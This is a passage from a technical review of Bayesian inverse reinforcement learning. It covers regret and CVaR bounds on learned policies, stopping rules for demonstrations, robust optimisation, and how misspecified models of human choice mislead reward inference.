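| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because keeping to the right lane is the biggest visible departure from a demonstration that used every lane. The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly because it accounts for the demonstrator repeatedly changing lanes when it could have stayed put, which makes a strong preference for any lane unlikely. Entropy and the average distance between rewards can't rank the policies, since each gives one number per posterior and the policies all share the same posterior.

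### When has the robot seen enough?

A bound of 0.94 is hard to interpret on its own. It is small compared with a possible loss of 10, but it would be large in a world where the best and worst policies differ by 1. Someone who wants to set a limit in advance therefore needs a scale that doesn't depend on the units of the reward. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide regret by the amount that a policy of uniformly random actions would lose:

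$$\text{normalised regret}(\pi,R)=\frac{V^*_R-V^\pi_R}{V^*_R-V^{\text{rand}}_R}$$

Normalised regret is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a random one. In the two-state example from the first section, an agent that starts in $A$ and always stays there has a regret of 8 under the original reward, 16 under the doubled one and 8 under the shaped one. A random policy has regrets of 10.75, 21.5 and 10.75, so the agent's normalised regret is 0.74 in all three cases.

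The robot stops asking for demonstrations when the 0.95 value-at-risk of normalised regret, with the allowance for sampling error, is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$ that the user chooses. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, for example, it stops when it is 95% sure of losing at most 30% of what random behaviour would lose.

Trinh and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in a gridworld, a driving task, a spacecraft-landing game, and a task of steering around a lava pit to a goal. They compared the rule with two simpler ones. The convergence rule stops when the policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. The validation rule sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy agrees with all of them. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if the robot never stops too early and never continues when its policy is already good enough.

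In the gridworld and the driving task, the regret rule had an F1 score near 1 at every threshold and used at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The two rules' F1 scores were not significantly different overall. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the regret rule (a median difference of 12%), but its accuracy was much lower. An unchanged policy may only mean that the latest demonstrations repeated information the robot already had. In that case the posterior stays wide, so under the regret rule the robot keeps requesting demonstrations. In the two continuous tasks, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

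Eleven people then taught a simulated agent in the gridworld and the driving task, without knowing which stopping rule was in use. The threshold was 0.3. After each round, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the learned policy matched their intent.

| Rule | Gridworld: share of states shown | Rating | Driving: share of states shown | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
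| Convergence | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Validation | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The saving in demonstrations was statistically significant, so the study gives good evidence that people can stop sooner. The evidence that they like the result better is weak, because the difference in ratings wasn't significant. The rule worked with real people even though they gave suboptimal demonstrations 14% of the time in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task. But Trinh and colleagues left testing a rule based on entropy to future work, so their results don't show whether tracking regret lets people stop sooner than tracking the posterior's width.

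They also offer a version for robots that already have a safe default policy. It stops when the robot is confident of improving on the default by a chosen percentage. However, that percentage is a fraction of the default's value, which changes under potential shaping. In the two-state example, always staying in $A$ is worth 10 under the original reward, and the best policy improves on it by 80%. Under the shaped reward, always staying in $A$ is worth 0, so the percentage is undefined. Normalised regret avoids this problem because its numerator and denominator are both differences in value between policies.

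### Atari games without planning for every reward

Planning for every sampled reward is feasible in a gridworld, but in a video game each planning problem can take hours of training. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoid this planning with Bayesian REX (for reward extrapolation), which learns from rankings of demonstrations. Under the comparison likelihood from the first section, a candidate reward can be scored from the total reward it assigns to each demonstration, without planning.

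They first train a neural network to turn each screen into 64 features, using the rankings together with tasks such as predicting the next screen. They then freeze the network and treat the reward as a weighted sum of those features, so only the weights remain uncertain. With 66 comparisons, a laptop produced 100,000 posterior samples in about five minutes, whereas the standard method needed more than ten hours for one sample. Evaluating a policy also takes little computation. The policy plays a few games to give its average feature totals, and multiplying these by each sampled set of weights gives its return under every sampled reward at once.

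Calculating regret would require the planning that this method avoids, so Brown and colleagues bound the return instead. They report its 5th percentile, a level that the policy should exceed with 95% posterior probability. This bound can show that one policy is riskier than another, but not how far either falls short of the best possible policy.

Given 12 mediocre demonstrations of each of five games, agents trained on the posterior's mean reward beat the best demonstration in every game. To test the bounds, Brown and colleagues added a policy that does nothing. Its true score is zero, but it can stay alive for a very long time, so it scores well under any reward that gives a little for each moment survived. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy had the highest average return over the posterior, 102.5, while the best of four partly trained agents had 57.6. Its 5th percentile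 was −1,557, and the agent's was 31.5. Choosing by this lower bound instead of the average would have avoided the do-nothing policy.

The result was less clear-cut for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The table shows the best partly trained agent, the do-nothing policy, and a policy trained on the most probable reward.

| Policy in Breakout | True score | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | 5th percentile after two more rankings |
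|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

At first the best policy had by far the riskiest bound. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so nothing in the data showed whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good. Two more rankings were enough to correct both bounds. One placed a game by the best policy above the demonstrations, and the other placed the do-nothing game below them. A poor bound can therefore mean either that a policy is bad or that the demonstrations don't cover what it does.

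### What a quantile misses

Value-at-risk does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. In case C, acting usually gains 1 but has a 5% chance of losing 1,000. With probability exactly 0.95, the regret is zero for acting and 1 for doing nothing. These are also their 0.95 values-at-risk, so a learner that minimises value-at-risk will act.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst 5% of the distribution, reverses the choice, as expected regret does. The table also includes a version of case C in which the chance of disaster is 3%.

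| Chance of disaster | Choice | Expected regret | 0.95 value-at-risk | 0.95 CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Act | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5% | Do nothing | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 3% | Act | 30 | 0 | 600 |
| 3% | Do nothing | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |

The 5% version is a borderline case. If 40 or more of 1,000 posterior samples are disasters, which happens about 94% of the time, the 961st regret is 1,000. The margin for sampling error would therefore usually lead the algorithm to reject acting, but only by luck. At 3%, the 961st regret is zero about 96% of the time, so acting appears safe. A higher level such as 0.99 would detect the 3% disaster but miss one with a probability of 0.5%.

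Expected regret and CVaR can't diverge in the same way. Regret is never negative, so the worst 5% of cases contribute at most the whole expected regret, and the 0.95 CVaR is at most 20 times the expected regret. CVaR is also never below value-at-risk. If a learner drives expected regret to zero, both tail measures therefore go to zero too, but value-at-risk can be zero at any level of expected regret.

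Normalising regret makes case C worse. A random policy acts half the time, so it loses 0.5 if acting is good and 500 if acting is bad. Doing nothing when acting is good loses 1, and acting when it is bad loses 1,000, so both mistakes have a normalised regret of 2. Even the expected normalised regret then favours acting, at 0.1 compared with 1.9 for doing nothing, and CVaR is 2 for both choices. The robot in the study by Trinh and colleagues follows the most probable reward, so in the 3% version it would act, and it would most likely have seen enough to meet the stopping rule. EPIC and STARC removed the difference in stakes in the same way.

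Fixing the size of the weight vector, as Brown and Niekum do, can have this effect too. If the reward had only one weight, for acting, normalisation would turn weights of 1 and −1,000 into 1 and −1. Normalisation preserves the stakes only if the reward has other features to measure them against, such as a known penalty for each minute of delay.

### Planning with the tail in view

If CVaR is the better measure of a policy's risk, it makes sense to choose the policy by it. Brown and Niekum had already tried this with value-at-risk, changing one action at a time as long as the 0.99 value-at-risk kept falling. In a small navigation task, the resulting policy avoided terrain whose reward the demonstration had left unclear. But finding the policy with the lowest value-at-risk is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

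CVaR is easier to optimise. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, call their method BROIL. Instead of working with losses, they work with a measure of performance $\psi(\pi,R)$, such as the return, for which low values are bad. CVaR is then the average over the worst outcomes, and BROIL looks for the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big].$$

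At $\lambda=1$ this gives the usual apprentice policy, which is optimal for the posterior mean reward, and at $\lambda=0$ only the tail matters. Suppose the disaster in case C has a return of −10 instead of −1,000. Acting then has an expected return of 0.45 and a CVaR of −10, while doing nothing has zero for both, so BROIL acts only if $\lambda$ is above 0.957.

The method is efficient because of an identity due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, which holds for any distribution, including a finite set of samples:

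$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_\sigma\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma-X)\big]\Big)$$

The return of a policy is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, so the problem becomes a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. Once they had the reward samples, Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

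The first test problem for BROIL was a factory that must decide when to replace ageing machine parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. With $\lambda=1$ the policy never replaces anything, and with $\lambda=0$ it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in two younger groups. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in the tail.

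For a single known reward, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but a random policy can hedge between rewards. If option $a$ is worth 1 under one reward and 0 under another, and option $b$ is the reverse, choosing by coin toss guarantees an average of 0.5 under either reward. This helps a factory with many machines, because the results can average out across them. A robot that has to make one irreversible choice has the same guaranteed average, but it still gets only one of the options and may end up with 0.

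BROIL's choice of policy also depends on what it measures performance against. Brown and colleagues compare two measures, the return itself and how far the return falls short of the demonstrator's, which they call baseline regret. In their second test, the demonstration went around some red cells on white ones, without showing how bad red cells were. With $\lambda=0$, the version using baseline regret avoided red cells entirely. The version using the return took a shortcut through one, because white cells might also be bad and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. Baseline regret differs from the regret defined at the start because it can be negative, when the learner does better than the demonstrator. The true regret would fit the same linear programme, because $V^*_R$ is a constant for each sampled reward, but it would require solving for all those constants.

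*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends BROIL to continuous tasks. At each training step, the method estimates the policy's return under every sampled reward and gives extra weight to the rewards under which the policy does worst. In one test, a robot had to learn to pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border from three comparisons between human-controlled runs. Javed and colleagues used Bayesian REX to infer a posterior over rewards, then trained one policy on the mean reward and another with the BROIL objective. The mean-reward policy collected 1.6 pieces of rubbish per episode and the BROIL policy collected 8.4. Both policies were trained on the same posterior, so no measure of its width could explain the difference.

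Attention to the tail doesn't necessarily raise the true return. No policy has a higher expected return over the posterior than the optimal policy for the mean reward, so either the mean must have represented the true reward badly or training on the mean reward must have stopped short of its optimum. Javed and colleagues also report the result for the best value of $\lambda$, which was 0.8 for the rubbish robot and 0.3 for an Atari boxing game. A learner that doesn't know the true reward can't choose $\lambda$ this way. Values near zero sometimes made training unstable, and in one navigation task the policy for $\lambda=0$ was worse than the one for 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR.

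### What the bound costs

The most obvious drawback is the amount of computation. Brown and Niekum ran their random walk through reward space for 10,000 steps and solved a planning problem at each one, though they could start from the previous solution. Bayesian REX avoids this repeated planning, but it bounds return instead of regret.

The bound also applies to only one policy in one environment. In the mud grid, two demonstrations reduced the detour's value-at-risk to zero. If the building work from the earlier example then lengthens the detour, the value-at-risk rises to 1.22 even though the posterior hasn't changed. The learner can recalculate the bound from its existing samples, but it has already stopped asking about the mud.

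If a learner estimates the bound for a thousand policies from the same posterior reward samples and picks the policy with the lowest estimate, that estimate is likely to be low partly by chance. The posterior is still valid, because the data haven't changed. The learner can correct the estimate by recomputing it for the chosen policy with fresh posterior samples.

Recent work on guarantees that don't rely on a posterior deals with the same difficulty. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) constructs bounds that hold simultaneously for every candidate policy, including whichever one the learner selects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses one part of the data to choose a candidate model and the other to test a bound on that model's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". This is a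 Seldonian algorithm. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such algorithms can certify the solutions they return but can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained. Brown and Niekum's method can at least evaluate such a policy.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines regret using CVaR. It compares each action with the one that has the best CVaR under the current posterior, not with the best action under the true reward. Doing nothing would then have no regret in case C. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a learner is suitably cautious, but it no longer measures what the learner loses by not knowing the reward.

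Sensitivity to the prior is harder to remove. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior throughout and left other priors to future work. In one test by Javed and colleagues, a robot arm had to reach a target near a region that no demonstration had entered. The posterior weight on that region ranged from −1 to 1, the full range the normalisation allowed, so any tail risk from entering it came from the prior.

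A simpler version shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose that crossing an unfamiliar region gives a reward of $w$ and avoiding it gives 0. If the prior for $w$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the 0.95 value-at-risk of the regret from avoiding the region is 0.9. With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, it is 0.16. The robot has seen nothing of the region in either case, but with a threshold of 0.2 it would ask for more demonstrations under the uniform prior and stop under the Gaussian one.

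One response is to demand a guarantee that holds even for the least favourable prior. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for agents that learn by trial and error over repeated episodes. It starts from an algorithm whose regret is bounded with high probability in every environment of a given class. Such a bound also holds on average under any prior over the class. Applied to reward inference, the same idea would lead back towards bounds like Syed and Schapire's, which need no prior but took thousands of demonstrations to become as tight as the Bayesian bound was after one.

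## The case that neither kind of narrowing shows the reward is right

Every measure discussed so far is computed from the reward posterior, which depends on a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, entropy, the average distance between rewards and value-at-risk can all be wrong together. The confidence level that Brown and Niekum attach to their bound doesn't protect against this, because it covers only sampling error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly limits its guarantees to estimation error within an assumed decision model. If people don't follow that model, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own.

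This problem is called misspecification. It arises when the learner's assumptions about people, or its set of candidate rewards, don't contain the truth.

### A thousand choices and a habit

Suppose that a person repeatedly chooses between options $a$ and $b$. Let $d$ be the true advantage of $a$ over $b$, and suppose it is −1, so $b$ is better. The person also has a habit of taking $a$, which acts on their choices like a bonus $h$ of 2 but does them no good. They therefore choose $a$ with probability

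$$P(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+h)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}=0.73.$$

The learner uses the Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta=1$, which has no term for habit. After 1,000 choices, 730 of them for $a$, its best estimate of $d$, the amount by which $a$ is better, is $\ln(0.73/0.27)=0.99$, with a posterior standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{1{,}000\times0.73\times0.27}=0.07$.

The learner's true regret is 1 every time it takes $a$, even though it does well by every measure of its posterior. If its prior for $d$ was Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the entropy has fallen from 1.42 to −1.23 nats. Two draws from the posterior practically always rank the options the same way, so the average EPIC distance is effectively zero. The posterior probability that $b$ is better is less than one in $10^{40}$, so the value-at-risk of taking $a$ is zero at any level anyone would use, and its expected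 regret is negligible. With 100,000 choices, the posterior standard deviation would be 0.007, but the true regret would still be 1.

No summary of the posterior could reveal the mistake. Someone without the habit who really prefers $a$ by 1 would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so the learner would arrive at the same posterior, correctly in this case.

### Where the posterior settles

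Statisticians have studied this behaviour for decades. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, a posterior based on a wrong model ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. These are the values that bring the model closest to the real distribution of the data. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution $P_0$ and a model $P_\theta$ is

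$$\text{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\ln p_0(x)-\ln p_\theta(x)\big].$$

After $n$ independent observations, the log of the posterior odds between two parameter values is roughly $n$ times the difference between their divergences. As $n$ grows, even a slightly better fit therefore produces overwhelming odds, whether or not the better-fitting value is true. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

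Berk also showed that the set can contain several values, and that the posterior need not converge within it. For instance, suppose the learner considers only $d=1$ and $d=-1$, but the person is indifferent and chooses at random. Each choice of $a$ multiplies the odds in favour of $d=1$ by $e$, and each choice of $b$ divides them by $e$, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 1,000 choices there is an 87% chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of one candidate. The candidate it favours is random and may later change.

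Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) prove in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that, when there is a single closest value $\theta^*$ and regularity conditions hold, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, whose width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves new versions of the theorem without the usual smoothness assumptions, for models where the log-likelihood and the log of the prior are both concave. The Boltzmann model of a single choice between two options has a log-likelihood that is concave in $d$.

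The posterior may also have the wrong width, even as a measure of uncertainty about $\theta^*$. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a learner that assumes its data have a variance of 1 when the real variance is $\sigma^2$. Its 95% interval for the mean extends $1.96/\sqrt n$ on either side of the estimate, but the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If $\sigma=3$, the interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time.

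The habit example doesn't have this fault. The model reproduces the person's choice probabilities exactly, so its 95% interval is accurate for $d+h$, but the learner mistakenly interprets $d+h$ as $d$.

### Trusting the demonstrator too much

A wrong model of the person also explains why Brown and Niekum's regret bound failed when a fifth of the demonstrator's steps were random. They calculated the bound with several values of $c$, their name for $\beta$. With $c$ above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. With $c=50$, they were often below the true loss. That value is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier work had used for expert demonstrations.

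The bounds became tighter as $c$ increased, so someone who judged them by tightness would have chosen the setting that failed. A calculation for one state shows how this can happen. If a random step is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, the demonstrator takes the best direction 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, a wrong step then loses $\ln(85/5)/c=2.83/c$ in value, which is 0.57 for $c=5$ but only 0.06 for $c=50$. A large $c$ implies near-perfect behaviour, so frequent mistakes are probable only under rewards where they hardly matter. Rewards under which mistakes lose a lot of value drop out of the posterior, and the bound falls as a result.

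Brown and Niekum also removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because they found the likelihood sensitive to pairs that occurred much more often than others. This limits how much confidence the learner can gain from seeing the same mistake many times. It also discards the information that an honest demonstrator gives by being consistent.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

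In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) found a difficulty with learning the model of the person along with the reward. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into actions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises their finding that many reward–planner pairs typically explain the same behaviour, and that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to identify the right pair in general.

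The 73% rate of choosing $a$ has at least four explanations:

- The person prefers $a$ by 1, has $\beta=1$ and has no habit.
- They prefer $b$ by 1 but have $\beta=-1$, so they tend to pick whatever is worse for them.
- They have no preference and a habit worth 1.
- They prefer $b$ by 1 and have a habit worth 2.

Only the last of the four is true, and it is the most complicated because it needs both a preference and a habit. A learner that favours simplicity will therefore choose one of the others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general result that there are always several degenerate solutions of this sort when a learner infers both preferences and habits from a single stream of data and favours joint simplicity.

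The theorems show that behaviour and a preference for simplicity aren't enough to learn what people want. Learning this may still be possible, but the learner needs some other assumption or evidence about how people choose. Everyone who infers rewards makes such assumptions, and the practical question is how accurate they have to be.

### Which mistakes are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for a learner with unlimited data. The person has a true reward $R^*$ and behaves according to some rule $g$, so the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$. The learner believes that the rule is $f$ and settles on a reward $R_H$ that satisfies

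$$f(R_H)=g(R^*).$$

They ask when $R_H$ is certain to have the same optimal policies as $R^*$, or to rank all policies in the same order. The answers below are for a learner that uses the Boltzmann model.

| What the learner gets wrong | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the value of $\beta$ | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, but the best action is still the likeliest | Yes | Not guaranteed |
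| The best action is not the likeliest | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The transition probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The second row also requires the person to take every action at least occasionally. The habit belongs in the third row because it makes the worse option more likely. With a weaker habit, worth less than 1, $b$ would still be the more likely choice, and the learner would choose correctly but underestimate $b$'s advantage. By the same standard, a learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error.

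A wrong $\beta$ is harmless here, though it ruined Brown and Niekum's bounds. One reason for the difference is that their demonstrator didn't follow the Boltzmann model at any $\beta$, since its random steps were as common where they lost a lot of reward as where they lost little. Another is that the scale of the reward affects a bound on regret but not a ranking of policies. A learner that assumes $\beta=50$ for someone whose $\beta$ is 5 recovers a reward a tenth of the right size, so it ranks every policy correctly but its bound on regret is ten times too low.

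*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a wrong $\beta$ amounts to a rescaled reward only if the learner's candidate rewards include the rescaled version. Brown and Niekum fixed the total size of the reward weights, so their learner couldn't shrink the reward and had to change its direction instead.

But the same paper also guarantees that if a nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. This is useful when experts make small mistakes, but offers little when they regularly act against their own interests, as the person with the habit does.

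### Small errors and large ones

The 2022 results treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they can't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ranking of policies. In a plain-language account of that work, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), they described the Boltzmann model as robust to "at least moderate misspecification".

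Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a bleaker conclusion in their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the error in an inferred reward with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and prove that if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, it is impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5.

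We can see why in the two-state example from the first section, where the best plan at $\gamma=0.9$ is to move to $B$ and stay there. Suppose the learner takes the demonstrator's discount factor to be 0.89. One reward that explains the demonstrator's choice probabilities exactly gives 1.18 for staying in $A$, 107 for moving to $B$, −11 for staying in $B$ and −119.8 for moving back. With a discount factor of 0.89, the best plan under this reward is still to settle in $B$. With the correct 0.9, the best plan under it is to settle in $A$, and an agent that starts in $A$ and follows that plan has a regret of 8 under the true reward. Shaping terms that cancel at 0.89 leave a remainder at 0.9, and with a large enough potential the remainder changes which plan is best.

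In this example, a learner that plans with the same wrong discount factor in the same environment still acts correctly, because its two errors cancel. The misleading reward contains values about 60 times as large as any in the true reward, and an error of 0.001 in the discount factor would require values roughly ten times larger again. A prior that favours small rewards would limit the damage by making such candidates very unlikely. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays in the set. The protection would then come from the prior, and the data can't confirm that the prior is right.

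They also prove that the Boltzmann model, like any continuous model of behaviour, offers no useful guarantee against small changes in the observed policy. Their choice of distance between rewards may make this result look worse than it is. If $b$ is better than $a$ by 0.02 and $\beta=1$, the person chooses $a$ 49.5% of the time. Raising that by one percentage point reverses the inferred preference, which is the largest possible error on a normalised scale, but acting on it loses only 0.02 in reward.

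Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small, adversarially chosen biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward, but they are more optimistic. Under further assumptions, they bound the error in the reward by a multiple of the error in the human model, so that better models of people reliably give better rewards. Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and a condition called strong log-concavity, which Hong and Bhatia don't show to be typical. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by the ordinary distance between rewards, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

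Experiments suggest that the human model matters a lot even without an adversary. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various irrationalities and compared a learner given the type of irrationality with one that always assumed the Boltzmann model with $\beta=10$. The wrong assumption did far more harm than any differences between the irrationalities. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person who planned at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because a larger one was beyond that range. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the distant one. A model that included the person's short-sightedness would have prevented this error.

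### Inferring β and allowing for habits

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis infer $\beta$ together with the reward, which would help with mistakes like those in the gridworld test. If the scale of the reward is fixed, frequent mistakes are evidence for a lower $\beta$, which raises the bound. Brown and Niekum left inferring $\beta$ to future work, noting that an existing method learned it from many demonstrations of differing quality.

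Inferring $\beta$ doesn't help with the habit, because a noise parameter can represent carelessness but not a consistent push towards the wrong option. The likelihood in this case contains only the product $\beta d$, so any positive $\beta$ implies that $a$ is better, and the only uncertainty is by how much.

The learner could enlarge its set of hypotheses to include the habit. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work that does this for other traits, such as sensitivity to risk and hyperbolic discounting, in which people's impatience is greatest over short delays. In our example, the learner would add $h$ to its model with a mean-zero Gaussian prior. The table shows what it would conclude from the same 1,000 choices and the same prior for $d$.

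| Standard deviation of the prior for $h$ | Estimate of $d$ | Entropy of $d$ (nats) | 0.95 value-at-risk of taking $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no habit) | 0.99 ± 0.07 | −1.23 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 ± 0.12 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 ± 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.20 ± 0.89 | 1.31 | 1.27 |

The true regret is 1 in every row, and only the last bound covers it. A larger model gives a posterior that represents the uncertainty more accurately, but it still recommends $a$. More choices of the same kind would hardly change the figures in the last two rows, because the data determine only $d+h$, and the split between $d$ and $h$ depends on the prior. A learner that models habits but assumes they are weak is almost as overconfident as one that ignores them.

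Different data can separate the two. Suppose the habit is to take whichever option is on the left, and $a$ has always been there. If we swap the options, the habit favours $b$, and the person chooses $a$ with probability $1/(1+e^{3})$, or about 5%. The log odds of choosing $a$ are 1 in the original arrangement and −3 after the swap, and their average is $d$, or −1. This works only because the habit follows the position. If the habit were attached to $a$ itself, the log odds would still be 1 after the swap.

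### Checking the model against behaviour

A posterior predictive check tests for misspecification directly. The learner draws rewards from its posterior, simulates the behaviour each implies, and compares the simulations with the person's actual behaviour. If the person's behaviour looks unusual among the simulations, something in the model is wrong.

A check on how often the person chooses each option would not detect the habit, since the person chose $a$ 73% of the time, as the model predicts. Such checks are weak in general because, as Skalse and Abate point out, any policy that takes every action with positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. If the learner allows every possible reward, no set of action frequencies from a single environment can contradict its model, however irrational the person is.

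Checks have more power when they test predictions that can't be made to fit the data by adjusting the reward. Brown and Niekum's gridworlds had 81 cells but only eight reward weights, so with $c=50$ the model would predict that mistakes are rare wherever they lose a lot of reward. Comparing the rate of mistakes in high-stakes and low-stakes states would probably have exposed the problem. The order of choices can also be informative. If someone chooses $a$ 73% of the time and each choice is independent, they should repeat their previous choice about 61% of the time. A rate of 90% would show that the choices aren't independent and the learner has counted the same evidence more than once.

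Testing on held-out decisions has a similar limit. If the learner sets aside 200 of the 1,000 choices and predicts them from the rest, it will do as well as anyone could, because the same habit produced both sets. Held-out choices from the same situation can detect overfitting, but not a bias that is always present. Choices from a changed situation can expose such a bias, but only if the change affects it. After the options swap places, the learner still expects $a$ 73% of the time. Ten choices would then be enough to refute it, because under its model the chance of seeing $a$ at most once is less than one in 10,000. Some errors in a reward appear only when an agent optimises it, which a later section discusses.

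All these tests compare predicted choices with actual ones, while regret depends on what is good for the person. To test for regret, the learner needs evidence about value that isn't shaped by the same habits. *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known or that someone can label. If the person takes $a$ 73% of the time when the reward for $b$ is known to be 1 higher, the learner can see the habit and correct for it elsewhere. The correction assumes that people behave the same way whether or not the learner knows the reward. If someone takes more care on the known tasks because money is at stake, the learner will underestimate the habit.

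## Do questions aimed at decisions reach a good policy sooner?

When a learner chooses its own questions, its measure of uncertainty affects what it learns. It can ask whatever will narrow its reward posterior most, to lower entropy, or whatever will improve its policy most, to lower regret. The first factual question dividing the four positions is whether aiming for low regret produces a good policy with fewer questions. If it doesn't, there is little practical reason to calculate regret when choosing questions. Nearly all the experiments below simulate a person who fits the learner's model reasonably well, so they test the choice of questions separately from misspecification.

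### The direct rule and its cost

The most direct approach is to ask the question that should leave the lowest expected regret. Let $p$ be the reward posterior and $p_y$ the posterior after answer $y$ to question $q$. The value of information of the question is the expected fall in the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

$$\text{VoI}(q)=\text{EVPI}(p)-\mathbb{E}_y\big[\text{EVPI}(p_y)\big]$$

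In the mud grid, watching the owner's first move reduces expected regret by 0.37, from 0.57 to a probability-weighted average of 0.20. Expected regret falls to 0.14 if the owner moves up, and to 0.31 if the owner enters the mud, in which case the learner switches to the direct route.

Bajgar and colleagues rejected this rule because it takes too much computation. For every candidate reward and every trajectory the expert might produce, the learner has to update its posterior, find the new apprentice policy and calculate its regret. A single posterior update took them about five minutes in a gridworld with 100 cells. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that need less computation.

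### Uncertainty about the person's next action

Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed the first such rule in 2009. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the learner asks for a demonstration in the state where its uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities, measured by entropy, is highest. The rule takes into account the expert's behaviour, but not whether the learner already knows the best action.

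Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states and $\beta=2$. In the first state, one action is worth 5 or 7 with equal probability and the other is worth 1, so the learner already knows which is better. In the second, each action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so either could be better. The rule scores the first state at 1 bit and the second at 0.86 bits, so the learner asks in the first state.

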